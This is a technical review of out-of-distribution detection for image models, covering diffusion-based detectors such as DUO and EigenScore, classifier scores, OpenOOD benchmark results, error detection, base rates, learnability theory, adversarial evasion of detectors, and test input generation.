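Many clean pictures could have produced a given noisy picture $y$. The denoiser with the lowest average error outputs their mean, weighted by how probable each one is. Let $D_p$ be the best denoiser for the familiar distribution $p$, and $D_q$ the best one for an unfamiliar distribution $q$. Javid and colleagues split the error that $D_p$ makes on an unfamiliar picture into two parts:

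$$x - D_p(y) = \big(x - D_q(y)\big) + \big(D_q(y) - D_p(y)\big)$$

Squaring this gives the square of each part plus a cross term, which averages to zero because $D_q$ outputs the mean of the plausible originals. Subtracting the average error on familiar pictures leaves

$$\text{gap} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\|x - D_q(y)\|^2 - \mathbb{E}_p\|x - D_p(y)\|^2}_{\text{difference in difficulty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\|D_q(y) - D_p(y)\|^2}_{\text{mismatch}\;\geq\;0}$$

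The mismatch always raises the error on unfamiliar pictures, but the difference in difficulty can raise or lower it. If the unfamiliar pictures are much easier to denoise, this difference outweighs the mismatch, and the error is lower on them than on familiar pictures.

Suppose the familiar data are single numbers from a standard bell curve, and the unfamiliar ones have the same mean but half the standard deviation. With noise of strength 1, $D_p$ halves its input. Its average squared error is 0.5 on familiar numbers and 0.3125 on unfamiliar ones. The best denoiser for the unfamiliar numbers would have an error of 0.2, so the difference in difficulty is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 and the mismatch is 0.3125 − 0.2 = 0.1125. These add up to a gap of −0.1875, so the unfamiliar numbers look more familiar than the training data if we judge by error.

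To test this on images, Javid and colleagues compared denoisers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with one trained on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. The mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of the advantage that house numbers had from being easier to denoise. Together, the two terms matched the measured gap to within 8.3%, so the formula describes these networks well even though it assumes perfect denoisers.

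This contradicts *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which argued that a denoiser's error is always larger, on average, for unfamiliar inputs. Its proof shows that $D_p$ does worse on unfamiliar data than $D_q$ would, which is true in the example (0.3125 against 0.2). But a detector has only $D_p$, so it has to compare $D_p$'s error on unfamiliar data (0.3125) with its error on familiar data (0.5). Shirin Shoushtari is an author of both papers, so the later one in effect corrects the earlier.

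### Two sheets and the space between them

Reconstruction can also fail when the familiar data form separate groups. Javid and colleagues give the example of familiar data on two parallel sheets, with the unfamiliar data on a third sheet midway between them. Only the position across the sheets matters. If the familiar sheets are at −1 and 1 and the unfamiliar one is at 0, the best denoiser for the familiar data turns a noisy position $y$ into

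$$D_p(y) = \tanh(y/\sigma^2)$$

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and is 0 at 0. With strong noise, $\sigma = 3$, a noisy familiar point at 1 could easily have come from either sheet. The denoiser averages the two possibilities and outputs 0.11, for a squared error of 0.79. For an unfamiliar point that stays at 0, the denoiser outputs exactly 0, so the error is zero.

With weak noise ($\sigma = 0.3$), a familiar point correctly gets a smaller error than an unfamiliar one. The denoiser maps a familiar point near 1 almost exactly to 1. If the noise moves an unfamiliar point from 0 to 0.3, the denoiser outputs 0.997, so the squared error is about 1.

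An output near 0 does not show that the two plausible answers are far apart. Their spread, called the posterior variance, is $1 - D_p(y)^2$ here. With $\sigma = 1$, it is 1 at the midpoint and 0.42 at either familiar sheet. Javid and colleagues prove that, in this example, the average posterior variance is higher for the unfamiliar data at every noise level, although the difference shrinks towards zero as the noise grows.

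Posterior variance works well in this example because the unfamiliar data lie exactly where the two sheets are equally plausible sources. An input at 5, far outside both sheets, would have a posterior variance close to 0, since there is almost no doubt about which sheet is the likelier source. By that measure it would look more familiar than the training data. But its reconstruction error would be about 16, so a detector needs both measurements to catch both kinds of input.

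### What else a diffusion model can measure

For pictures, the plausible originals can differ in thousands of directions, so the posterior variance becomes a covariance matrix. This matrix equals $\sigma^2$ times the rate at which the denoiser's output changes with its input, so researchers can avoid computing all of it by changing the noisy picture slightly and measuring how much the restored one changes. EigenScore, the method of Shoushtari and colleagues, searches for the few directions with the largest variance and adds up those variances over several noise levels. It works only if the variance differs between inputs. In the bell-curve example the variance is 0.5 for every input, so EigenScore would do no better than guessing.

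DiffPath measures how large a diffusion model's noise predictions are, and how fast they change, as a picture goes from clean to noisy. It then checks whether these values would be unusual for familiar pictures. Shoushtari and colleagues point out that the values can be either lower or higher for unfamiliar pictures. SCOPED uses the ratio between the log-density's slope, which a diffusion model estimates indirectly, and its curvature.

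Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *GEPC*, test whether the model treats a picture consistently when someone flips, rotates or shifts it. If $P_g$ is one of these transformations, the detector transforms the noisy picture, denoises it, reverses the transformation and compares the result with the ordinary output. Up to a factor that depends only on the noise level, it measures

$$\left\|\,P_g^{-1} D(P_g\, y) - D(y)\,\right\|^2$$

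and averages this over transformations and noise levels. If the training distribution is symmetric, so is its best denoiser, and the two outputs should agree. Training enforces this only where there are training pictures, so the outputs may disagree elsewhere. As a by-product, the method produces a map of where in the picture they disagree. Rouzoumka and colleagues also applied it to radar images, where the task was to find targets against background clutter.

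The symmetry assumption is questionable for everyday photographs, which have a top and a bottom. Javid and colleagues even use rotated and upside-down pictures as stand-ins for unfamiliar ones.

Javid and colleagues' own method, DUO, combines reconstruction error with the sensitivity of features inside the network. Sensitivity can distinguish inputs that produce the same feature values. For example, suppose a feature equals $x$ for familiar inputs between 0 and 1, and $2(x - 2)$ for unfamiliar inputs between 2 and 2.5. Its values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 for both groups, so they can't separate the two, but the feature changes twice as fast with $x$ for the unfamiliar inputs. DUO measures sensitivity at an intermediate layer because later layers can cancel the changes before they reach the output.

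To set up DUO, they use 500 familiar pictures and no unfamiliar ones:

1. They choose the layer whose sensitivity best separates the familiar pictures from rotated and flipped copies.
2. They choose the three noise levels at which that layer's sensitivity varies least between familiar pictures.
3. They rescale the sensitivity and the reconstruction error so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on familiar pictures.
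4. They choose the weight of each from how strongly it responds to the rotated and flipped copies.

DUO nudges the noisy version of a new picture forwards and backwards in 32 random directions at each noise level and adds up the three largest components of the layer's response. It gives reconstruction about a fifth of the weight for CIFAR-10 and about half for CelebA.

### The comparison on 12 pairs

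Javid and colleagues used each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA in turn as the familiar set and the other three as unfamiliar, which gives 12 pairs. The times are for one picture on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Javid and colleagues give no times for likelihood or SCOPED.

| Method | What it measures | Average AUROC | Lowest AUROC | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | Estimated density | 0.584 | 0.480 | – |
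| SCOPED | Slope and curvature of the log-density | 0.756 | 0.446 | – |
| LMD | How well the model fills in hidden parts | 0.771 | 0.569 | 190.85 |
| DiffPath | Path through the noise levels | 0.784 | 0.328 | 0.29 |
| GEPC | Consistency under symmetries | 0.784 | 0.427 | 0.15 |
| DDPM-OOD | Similarity of original and restored picture | 0.817 | 0.462 | 3.62 |
| EigenScore | Posterior covariance | 0.838 | 0.427 | 9.48 |
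| DUO | Reconstruction error and feature sensitivity | 0.897 | 0.544 | 0.28 |

DUO has the best average score, and most of that score comes from sensitivity. Sensitivity alone averages 0.856, compared with 0.704 for plain reconstruction error alone. DUO runs the network 197 times per picture, and can do many of those runs in parallel, while EigenScore needs 7,000 runs. DUO still takes 0.28 seconds per picture, which is too slow to check every frame from a video camera.

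DDPM-OOD also relies on reconstruction, yet its AUROC on CIFAR-10 and SVHN was 0.944, compared with 0.148 for plain squared error. According to Shoushtari and colleagues, it uses perceptual quality scores, which may explain the difference, since the error decomposition applies only to squared error. However, DDPM-OOD isn't dependable. Its AUROC for SVHN was 0.208 with a model trained on small ImageNet pictures.

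DUO's lowest AUROC, 0.544, is for CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and CelebA as the unfamiliar one. On this pair, sensitivity alone performs at about chance (0.501), while reconstruction alone reaches 0.697. Because the setup procedure used rotated copies of CIFAR-100 pictures, it gave reconstruction too little weight, only about a third. When Javid and colleagues used some CelebA pictures to choose the layer and noise levels, the AUROC rose to 0.769, but this requires knowing what unfamiliar inputs to expect.

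DiffPath got 0.887 on the same pair, but its results aren't directly comparable with the others because it used one model, trained on CelebA, for all 12 pairs. The "unfamiliar" faces therefore came from the dataset its model was trained on. That can also lower the score. With SVHN as the familiar set and CelebA as the unfamiliar one, DiffPath's AUROC was 0.328, the lowest in the comparison.

Most methods could barely distinguish CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, EigenScore reached 0.880 and DUO 0.876, a difference much smaller than the random error expected from 500 pictures of each kind. The other diffusion methods stayed below 0.62. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, DUO was best with only 0.657.

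These results come from the DUO paper, and the comparison with EigenScore depends on whose figures one uses. Shoushtari and colleagues report an average of 0.869 for EigenScore on the same 12 pairs, which halves DUO's lead. They got 0.834 with one fixed setting, so the higher figure probably comes from tuning the noise levels on validation data. On four near-OOD pairs, Javid and colleagues report averages of 0.835 for DUO and 0.794 for EigenScore, but the EigenScore paper gives 0.849 for its own method. Most of the older methods' results are identical in the two papers, so the second paper doesn't independently confirm them.

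### Larger pictures

Most of these pictures are only 32 × 32 pixels. Javid and colleagues also tested a model trained on human faces at 256 × 256 pixels, with animal faces and microscope images as the unfamiliar sets.

| Method | Animal faces | Microscope images |
|---|---|---|
| LMD | 0.485 | 0.552 |
| EigenScore | 0.532 | 0.899 |
| DiffPath | 0.593 | 0.998 |
| GEPC | 0.818 | 0.834 |
| DUO | 0.999 | 0.999 |

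DUO's advantage on animal faces is large, and the other methods' failures show that the task isn't trivial for a diffusion model. But the training set contains only one kind of subject, and a person would never confuse animal faces with that subject. The task was harder with a more varied training set. With a model trained on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, DUO's AUROC was 0.952 for house numbers and 0.813 for close-up textures. A later version of DiffPath reached 0.860 on the textures. Neither test used a near-OOD set, so it's unclear whether DUO could recognise a new breed of dog or an unfamiliar vehicle in a large photograph.

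DUO also requires a diffusion model trained on the familiar data. Training one takes a lot of computation when the pictures are large, and may be impossible when there are few of them.

### When should a robot hand stop and recover?

Diffusion models can generate plans as well as pictures. A robot's plan is a trajectory, a sequence of positions and movements, and a model trained on successful trajectories can check whether a new one resembles them.

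In *Diffusing Trajectory Optimization Problems for Recovery During Multi-Finger Manipulation*, Kumar, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model to recognise unfamiliar positions of a robot hand that turns a small screwdriver with its thumb and two fingers. A knock can leave the fingers in a position from which further turning would make the hand drop the screwdriver. At each check, the model generates several trajectories that start from the current position. The system adds noise to them at three strengths and estimates their likelihood from how well the model removes it. If the average estimate falls below a threshold, the hand stops turning and tries to recover.

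The same model supplies a position to return to. It begins generating a trajectory that must start from the current position, but the system drops this requirement partway through, so the remaining steps move the starting point towards positions that are common in the training data. A separate planner works out which fingers to lift and where to put them.

In ten trials on a real robot hand, a researcher kept poking the screwdriver with a wooden rod. Of the recoveries, 63.2% returned the hand to a position that the model rated as familiar, and in the other 36.8% the hand dropped the screwdriver. The same likelihood is used both to trigger a recovery and to judge whether it succeeded, so how far the screwdriver turned is better evidence. The hand turned it by 1.08 radians on average, compared with 0.55 for a rival method that failed to detect when recovery was necessary. With so few trials,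 the 95% confidence intervals are wide and overlap. In simulation, with more trials, the averages were 1.51 radians with recovery and 1.15 without.

Kumar and colleagues also tried planning the recovery by searching directly for movements that raised the likelihood. The real hand then dropped the screwdriver in every recovery attempt, and the simulated hand dropped it in 96.1% of attempts. They suspect the likelihood changes too irregularly with the hand's position for such a search to work, even though the likelihood is useful for detecting when to recover.

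## How well do detectors predict a network's errors?

Kumar and colleagues' robot hand used one diffusion model both to plan movements and to recognise unfamiliar positions. Detectors can similarly reuse a classifier. An image classifier turns a picture into a list of numbers called features, then combines them into one logit per class. A detector that uses the features or logits needs no separate model of the input. But people who use such a detector usually want to know whether the classifier's answer is wrong, and an unfamiliar input doesn't always lead to a wrong answer.

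### Four scores

The simplest score is the softmax confidence, also called the maximum softmax probability (MSP). If $f_k(x)$ is the logit of class $k$, then

$$\mathrm{MSP}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(x)}}$$

and a low value marks the input as OOD. MSP depends only on the differences between logits, so it discards their overall level. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.67, and so do logits of 12, 11 and 10.

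The energy score keeps the overall level. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GOOD*, define it as

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

and a high value marks the input as OOD. The two sets of logits above have energies of −2.4 and −12.4, so the second looks more familiar. What energy discards is how clearly one class wins. Logits of 5, 0 and 0 have an energy of −5.01, and so do logits of 4.31, 4.31 and 0, although the first set gives a confidence of 0.99 and the second is a tie.

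Gao and colleagues interpret energy as a negative log-density, up to a constant. This interpretation is loose, because adding the same number to all of a picture's logits changes its energy but not the usual training loss. The loss therefore doesn't force the energy to match how common the picture is. They cite an analysis of training gradients which suggests that familiar inputs tend to get low energies anyway.

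The Mahalanobis distance uses the features, $z$. It treats the training features of each class as a bell-shaped cloud with its own centre $\mu_k$, and usually gives all the clouds the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The score is the squared distance to the nearest centre, measured relative to the normal spread in each direction:

$$M(x) = \min_k\,(z-\mu_k)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_k)$$

If the features have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a picture 2 units from the centre in the first direction scores 4, while one 0.5 units away in the second scores 25. This method describes each class only by its centre and a spread shared by all classes. If the features of dogs form two separate clusters, it therefore treats the empty space between them as the most familiar. A relative version subtracts the distance to a single distribution fitted to all the classes together,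 much as a log-likelihood ratio subtracts the log-likelihood under a background model.

The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of the clouds. It scales every feature list to length 1, stores the lists of the training pictures, and measures the distance from the new picture to its $k$-th nearest stored neighbour:

$$D_k(x) = \left\|\frac{z}{\|z\|} - z_{(k)}\right\|$$

The scaling discards the features' overall magnitude, which can be informative because, as Kang and colleagues found, features often shrink on unfamiliar inputs. The similarity score that outperformed Kim and Yoon's normalizing flow also used this scaling.

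Neither feature score can detect a difference that the features don't record. If a classifier is trained to distinguish cats from trucks, its features may leave out details that don't help with that task, even if those details would show that a picture came from a faulty camera.

### Training with sample outliers

Outlier Exposure changes the classifier itself by adding an extra collection of outliers to its training. In Gao and colleagues' version, a small network $\psi$ reads the energy and produces $q(x) = 1/(1+e^{-\psi(E(x))})$, which should be close to 1 for familiar pictures and 0 for outliers. The total loss is

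$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[-\log q(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}[-\log(1-q(x))]\Big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new terms. The loss contains no information about any kind of outlier that is missing from the extra collection.

Collecting suitable outliers is difficult, so Gao and colleagues generate them with a diffusion model. They start with a prompt that names a familiar class, then steer each denoising step to raise the energy or the nearest-neighbour distance. They mix pictures made with 25 combinations of settings, because weak steering produces pictures that are hard to distinguish from the training data, while strong steering produces pictures so strange that the classifier learns only a loose boundary.

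Gao and colleagues report better detection with these pictures than with earlier ways of generating outliers. Their final score is a weighted average of energy and nearest-neighbour distance, but the weight depends on how much the distances across the whole test set differ from those of familiar pictures. This gives their method an advantage over detectors that score each picture separately, and it's unclear how to set the weight when unfamiliar inputs arrive one at a time among thousands of ordinary ones.

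### Near-OOD and far-OOD results

OpenOOD v1.5 (Zhang et al., 2023) is the broadest comparison in a single framework, with about 40 methods tested. Each cell below gives the AUROC on near-OOD images, then on far-OOD images. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet. ReAct caps unusually large feature values before computing the energy, and ASH removes most of the values in a late layer.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet |
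|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.880 / 0.907 | 0.833 / 0.901 | 0.760 / 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 / 0.912 | 0.825 / 0.909 | 0.759 / 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 / 0.897 | 0.619 / 0.747 | 0.554 / 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 / 0.922 | 0.826 / 0.881 | 0.770 / 0.864 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 / 0.930 | 0.816 / 0.932 | 0.711 / 0.902 |
| ReAct | 0.871 / 0.904 | 0.819 / 0.923 | 0.774 / 0.937 |
| ASH | 0.753 / 0.785 | 0.824 / 0.939 | 0.782 / 0.957 |
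| Outlier Exposure | 0.948 / 0.960 | 0.848 / 0.890 | – |

No detector is best on every dataset, and ASH is the best of these on ImageNet but the worst on CIFAR-10. Years of work on new scores had raised the AUROC only from 0.760 to 0.782 on near-OOD ImageNet pictures, compared with 0.852 to 0.957 on far-OOD ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers had mostly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD sets.

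Changing the network helped more with near-OOD pictures. ASH reached 0.822 when Zhang and colleagues used a classifier trained with AugMix, which mixes several distorted copies of each training picture. Transformers brought no clear gain over the older convolutional networks, and ASH and ReAct did much worse on transformers. A simple classifier built on DINOv2, a network pretrained on a very large image collection without labels, was better than the ordinary classifier in every OOD comparison. However, that collection may have included many of the objects that counted as unfamiliar because they were not in the classifier's list of labels.

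These figures are three years old, so they are more useful for comparing types of score than for judging what is possible now. Softmax confidence performed similarly in a newer test. In Gao and colleagues' 2025 experiments on 100 ImageNet classes, its AUROC averaged 0.900 over four sets of nature photographs, scenes and textures, but a threshold that correctly handled 95% of one group misjudged 48% of the other.

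Zhang and colleagues left out detectors based on generative models, because these need their own architectures and training, hadn't worked at the scale of ImageNet, and were generally less accurate. Shafaei and colleagues compared both kinds on the same test in 2018. Their density model, PixelCNN++, did worse than guessing in some settings, and a simple network that compresses and reconstructs each picture beat it on every dataset. But they scored pictures with PixelCNN++ using only the raw likelihood, and several later corrections to that score work much better.

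Newer diffusion detectors seem to have caught up with softmax confidence on small pictures. Javid and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.876 for DUO at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, close to the 0.880 for softmax confidence in the table. The tests differ, though, because OpenOOD's near-OOD group also includes Tiny ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes. The classifier learned from class labels, which DUO doesn't need.

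### Testing on outliers the detector has already seen

Most detectors have a threshold or other settings that someone has to choose. If researchers choose them using the same outliers on which they report results, the detector may only have learned to recognise those outliers. Shafaei and colleagues designed a procedure called OD-test to prevent this. It uses three datasets:

1. The familiar data, such as handwritten digits, train the underlying network.
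2. One set of outliers, such as pictures of clothing, is for choosing the detector's settings.
3. A different set of outliers, such as printed letters, is for measuring its accuracy.

They repeat this for every suitable combination of datasets, 308 for each method, with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar pictures. An ordinary classifier trained to separate the familiar pictures from the first outliers gave the clearest result. It was almost perfect on new pictures from those two sets, but its accuracy fell to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing, when the outliers came from the third set.

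Even the best methods scored only about 60% to 78% on the more complex pictures. These figures look worse than the AUROCs in the table partly because OD-test counts errors caused by the choice of threshold. AUROC doesn't depend on a single threshold, so a detector can have an excellent AUROC on each of two outlier sets even if the two sets need different thresholds.

Benchmark designers have followed part of this advice. In the first version of OpenOOD, some of the outliers available for training belonged to the same classes as the test outliers, which made the task close to ordinary classification. Zhang and colleagues removed the shared classes in v1.5, but some of the pictures still share a source. For CIFAR-10, the detectors' settings are chosen using 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet, and the near-OOD test includes other Tiny ImageNet classes. Outlier Exposure also benefits when the test pictures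 resemble its training outliers. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, it had the highest near-OOD AUROC in the benchmark, 0.883, but only 0.814 on far-OOD pictures, which looked less like its training outliers.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A classifier trained only on photographs may correctly label a pencil sketch of a dog but mislabel an ordinary photograph of a dog half hidden behind a sofa. A perfect OOD detector would still reject the sketch and accept the photograph. This matters in practice because the ImageNet classifier in Zhang and colleagues' main test was wrong on 24% of ordinary test pictures.

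Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a safety monitor should detect errors directly. They define the scope of a classifier $f$ as the set of inputs that it gets right,

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

where $\Omega(x)$ is the correct answer. The monitor's task is to reject everything outside this set. The definition depends on the classifier, as it should, because two classifiers trained on the same pictures make different mistakes.

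It also avoids having to decide where the training distribution ends. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 pictures in steps, and one classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2% and 37.9%. The pictures don't become OOD at any obvious point. If we draw the line at the first step, a perfect OOD detector rejects about four correct answers for every wrong one at that step.

To measure the mismatch, they simulated a perfect OOD detector on 27 combinations of familiar and unfamiliar pictures, each with two classifiers. The unfamiliar pictures showed new classes, had changes such as blur, or contained adversarial changes. With new classes, every rejection was correct because no available label was right, but in most of these tests the detector still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, all on familiar pictures. With the other two kinds, it missed a larger share of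 the errors and also rejected many correct answers.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real detectors and found that the ranking depended on whether the goal was to catch errors or OOD pictures. Outside-the-Box, which draws a box around the training features of each class and rejects anything outside, caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of OOD pictures. Fitting the boxes only to training pictures that the classifier got right raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision. This excluded few pictures (127 of 50,000 for one classifier), but misclassified pictures tend to be outliers that stretch the boxes.

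Measuring unfamiliarity doesn't require knowing the right answer, which helps when right answers are expensive to obtain or don't exist. Shafaei and colleagues treat the decision to reject an input as separate from the prediction, so one detector can serve several networks, or use a different network from the one it protects. The need for right answers is only a limited objection to Guérin and colleagues' approach, because they use labels to measure how many errors a monitor catches, not to run it, and the standard image sets already have labels.

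Shafaei and colleagues also argue that a model trained to predict another network's errors relies, like any learned model, on its training and test inputs coming from the same distribution. It may have learned what ordinary mistakes look like and still be wrong about an input unlike any it was trained on. Guérin and colleagues partly address this problem by recommending including OOD inputs in tests of error detection, which researchers rarely do.

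Error detection therefore seems the better goal when someone has to decide whether to act on an answer, provided that the test includes many kinds of unfamiliar input. Benchmarks that ignore errors can favour detectors that accept inputs the classifier gets wrong. In OpenOOD's "full-spectrum" test, a detector has to accept corrupted and restyled pictures as long as they show known classes. The near-OOD AUROC of softmax confidence on ImageNet falls from 0.760 to 0.608 in this test. But the classifier is right on only 54% of the pictures that the detector has to accept, so some of the rejections counted as false alarms would have been useful warnings.

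### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

The benchmarks use many unfamiliar pictures, but a deployed system may rarely receive one. If a share $\pi$ of inputs is unfamiliar, and the detector flags a share $t$ of these and a share $f$ of the rest, the probability that an alarm is correct is

$$P(\text{unfamiliar} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

This is why only about 2% of the alarms were correct in the earlier example, where one input in 1,000 was unfamiliar, even though that detector would be excellent by benchmark standards. The table below shows how the share of correct alarms depends on the false alarm rate for the same share of unfamiliar inputs. The AUROCs assume that the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves with the same spread.

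| Unfamiliar inputs caught | Ordinary inputs flagged | AUROC | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 71% | 0.78 | 0.1% |
| 95% | 5% | 0.990 | 1.9% |
| 95% | 1% | 0.998 | 8.7% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 0.9996 | 49% |

The first row has about the same AUROC as ASH on near-OOD ImageNet images. For about half of its alarms to be correct, a detector needs a much higher AUROC than any method in OpenOOD reaches.

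Even a perfect OOD detector can miss most of a network's errors when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and a classifier is wrong on all of them and on 5% of the familiar ones. It makes 4,995 errors on familiar inputs and 100 on unfamiliar ones, so a perfect detector would catch only about 2% of its errors. In Guérin and colleagues' tests, a perfect detector caught far more, but only because unfamiliar pictures made up a much larger share of the inputs.

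When a detector wrongly flags a familiar input as unfamiliar, the alarm can still correctly warn of an error. In the second row of the table, the detector flags 95 unfamiliar inputs and 4,995 familiar ones. If the network misclassified 1,500 of those familiar inputs and all 95 unfamiliar ones, 31% of the alarms would be for inputs it got wrong. A detector based on softmax confidence might achieve something like this, because classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, but a detector that responds only to unusual lighting might not.

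What happens after an alarm determines whether any of these rates is acceptable. One useful alarm in 50 may be enough if each alarm sends a scan to a radiologist for a second look, but it clearly isn't enough if each alarm makes a car brake hard.

### What no detector can guarantee

No detector that judges one input at a time by a fixed score can work for every kind of unfamiliar input, however well it is engineered. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved that for any such score, even one that uses the exact training distribution $P$, there is another distribution $Q$ on which the detector does no better than guessing.

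The proof assumes that different inputs can share the same score. Suppose $P$ produces four pictures, A, B, C and D, equally often, and the score is 1 for A and B and 2 for C and D. A faulty process $Q$ that produces only A and C, equally often, gives the same distribution of scores, so every threshold flags the same share of pictures from both processes. A different score could distinguish these two processes, but it would fail on some other $Q$.

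Detectors may still work on house numbers or animal faces, since the undetectable $Q$ may be very artificial, as in the example. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath conclude that researchers should state which unfamiliar distributions they want to detect, because comparing two scores makes little sense otherwise.

Their second result covers the case where $Q$ sometimes produces inputs that $P$ can also produce. No test of single inputs can then separate the two without error, and a model that estimates $P$ wrongly can be a better detector than the exact $P$. This is because the best test uses the ratio $p(x)/q(x)$, which a wrong model might happen to resemble.

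Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask whether a detector can learn its task from familiar data alone. They call detection learnable if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best available rule as the number of training examples grows, at a rate that holds for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions considered.

If all pairs of familiar and unfamiliar distributions are allowed, this is impossible for any family of rules that offers a real choice. The problem arises when the two distributions overlap, for example when both produce the same blurry picture. A rule that accepts everything makes no mistakes on familiar inputs, and one that rejects everything makes none on unfamiliar inputs, but no single rule achieves both. The best compromise depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, which can't be learned from the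 training data.

Removing the overlap isn't enough. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is still not learnable if three conditions hold:

- For every input, at least one available rule would flag it.
- The rules have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that they can divide into two groups in every possible way.
- There is no limit on how many different inputs a rule can accept.

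The second condition is surprising, because a finite VC dimension normally guarantees that classification is learnable. That guarantee doesn't hold here because the training data contain no examples of one of the two groups.

Fang and colleagues also identify cases where detection is learnable. For fully connected networks, when familiar and unfamiliar data don't overlap, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible pictures the size of CIFAR-10's, so the result gives little reason to trust a detector trained on 50,000 of them. A more useful result covers a fixed, finite list of familiar distributions. Detection is then learnable if and only if, for each distribution on the list, a single rule is nearly optimal both on the familiar data and on every unfamiliar distribution that might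 accompany it.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability by letting the number of examples needed depend on the unknown distributions. Detection is still impossible if we assume only that the two distributions don't overlap, because unfamiliar inputs can lie arbitrarily close to familiar ones. It becomes possible if the distributions are separated by more than a known distance $\tau$, or if one of their densities doesn't change too abruptly. If the familiar data also lie within a region of limited size, the number of examples needed can be fixed in advance.

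When the gap is $\tau$, Garov and Chaudhuri's general algorithm accepts an input if it lies within $\tau$ of a training example and rejects it otherwise. This is the nearest-neighbour detector with $k = 1$, so the theorem helps to explain why that method can work. But the training examples have to cover the familiar region closely enough. If the data vary in ten directions and covering each takes ten steps, full coverage requires around ten billion examples. A network's features may reduce the number of directions and may also create the gap, but neither is certain for untested inputs.

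### Inputs chosen to deceive a detector

Detectors generally perform poorly against someone who is trying to deceive them. Zhang and colleagues cite 2023 work that found that attackers can easily defeat existing OOD detectors, and that adding a detector gives attackers another component to attack. An attacker might make a strange input look familiar, or make ordinary inputs trigger so many false alarms that the system becomes useless.

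Gao and colleagues' generator suggests why detectors are easy to fool. It follows the slope of the energy or the nearest-neighbour distance to find pictures with a higher score. Anyone who can compute that slope can follow it in the opposite direction to make an unfamiliar picture look ordinary to the detector. Hein and colleagues found a similar weakness in networks trained with the noise penalty, which had very low confidence on ordinary noise but not on noise that a search had altered.

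Many published tests of detectors on adversarial pictures don't include attacks designed to fool the detector. Guérin and colleagues used three standard attacks, all of which altered the pictures to fool only the classifier. A good result in such a test shows that the detector detects the side effects of attacks on the classifier. An attacker who knows about the detector can search for changes that fool the classifier without those side effects.

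## How is realism checked when networks are tested?

Engineers also have to judge the realism of inputs before a network is put into use, because they create many of its test inputs. A collection of labelled photographs rarely covers every kind of input a classifier will receive, and labelling more is expensive. A test input generator automatically makes new pictures, usually by altering labelled ones, and searches for those that change the classifier's answer.

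A changed answer isn't always a fault. If a generator turns a handwritten 5 into a grey smear, the classifier still has to output a digit, and every digit is wrong. The classifier won't receive that smear in practice, so the failure is weak evidence of how it will perform for users. Engineers who investigate such failures also have less time for the ones that users will encounter.

An ordinary program can report an error when it receives a bad input, such as a negative number given to a function for the square roots of positive numbers, but an image classifier accepts any picture of the right size. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) therefore defines an input as valid if a human expert can confidently assign it a label from the task. Validity differs from realism, because a digitally altered dog may look extremely unrealistic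 and still be recognisable as a dog, while an ordinary photograph of a car is realistic but invalid for a classifier of animals.

### How a search finds a wrong answer

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, built a generator that works with several kinds of generative model. With a diffusion model, it works as follows:

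1. The model turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture of a chosen class. The search goes ahead only if the classifier labels this picture correctly.
2. The program makes 25 copies of the vector, adds a little random noise to each, and has the model turn them into pictures.
3. It scores each picture by the classifier's confidence in the expected class minus its highest confidence in any other class.
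4. It keeps the ten vectors with the lowest scores and replaces the rest with new ones, each made by joining parts of two survivors and adding noise. If the best score hasn't changed, it doubles the noise.
5. It stops when a score falls below zero, which means that the classifier has changed its answer, or after 250 rounds.

Suppose the first picture shows a cat, and the classifier gives "cat" 0.80 and "dog" 0.15, for a score of 0.65. Some rounds later, a picture gets 0.46 for "cat" and 0.49 for "dog", so the score is −0.03 and the search ends. An engineer has to check whether the picture still shows any of the classes, and whether it still shows a cat. If the search has turned the cat into a dog, the classifier is right and the test has found no fault.

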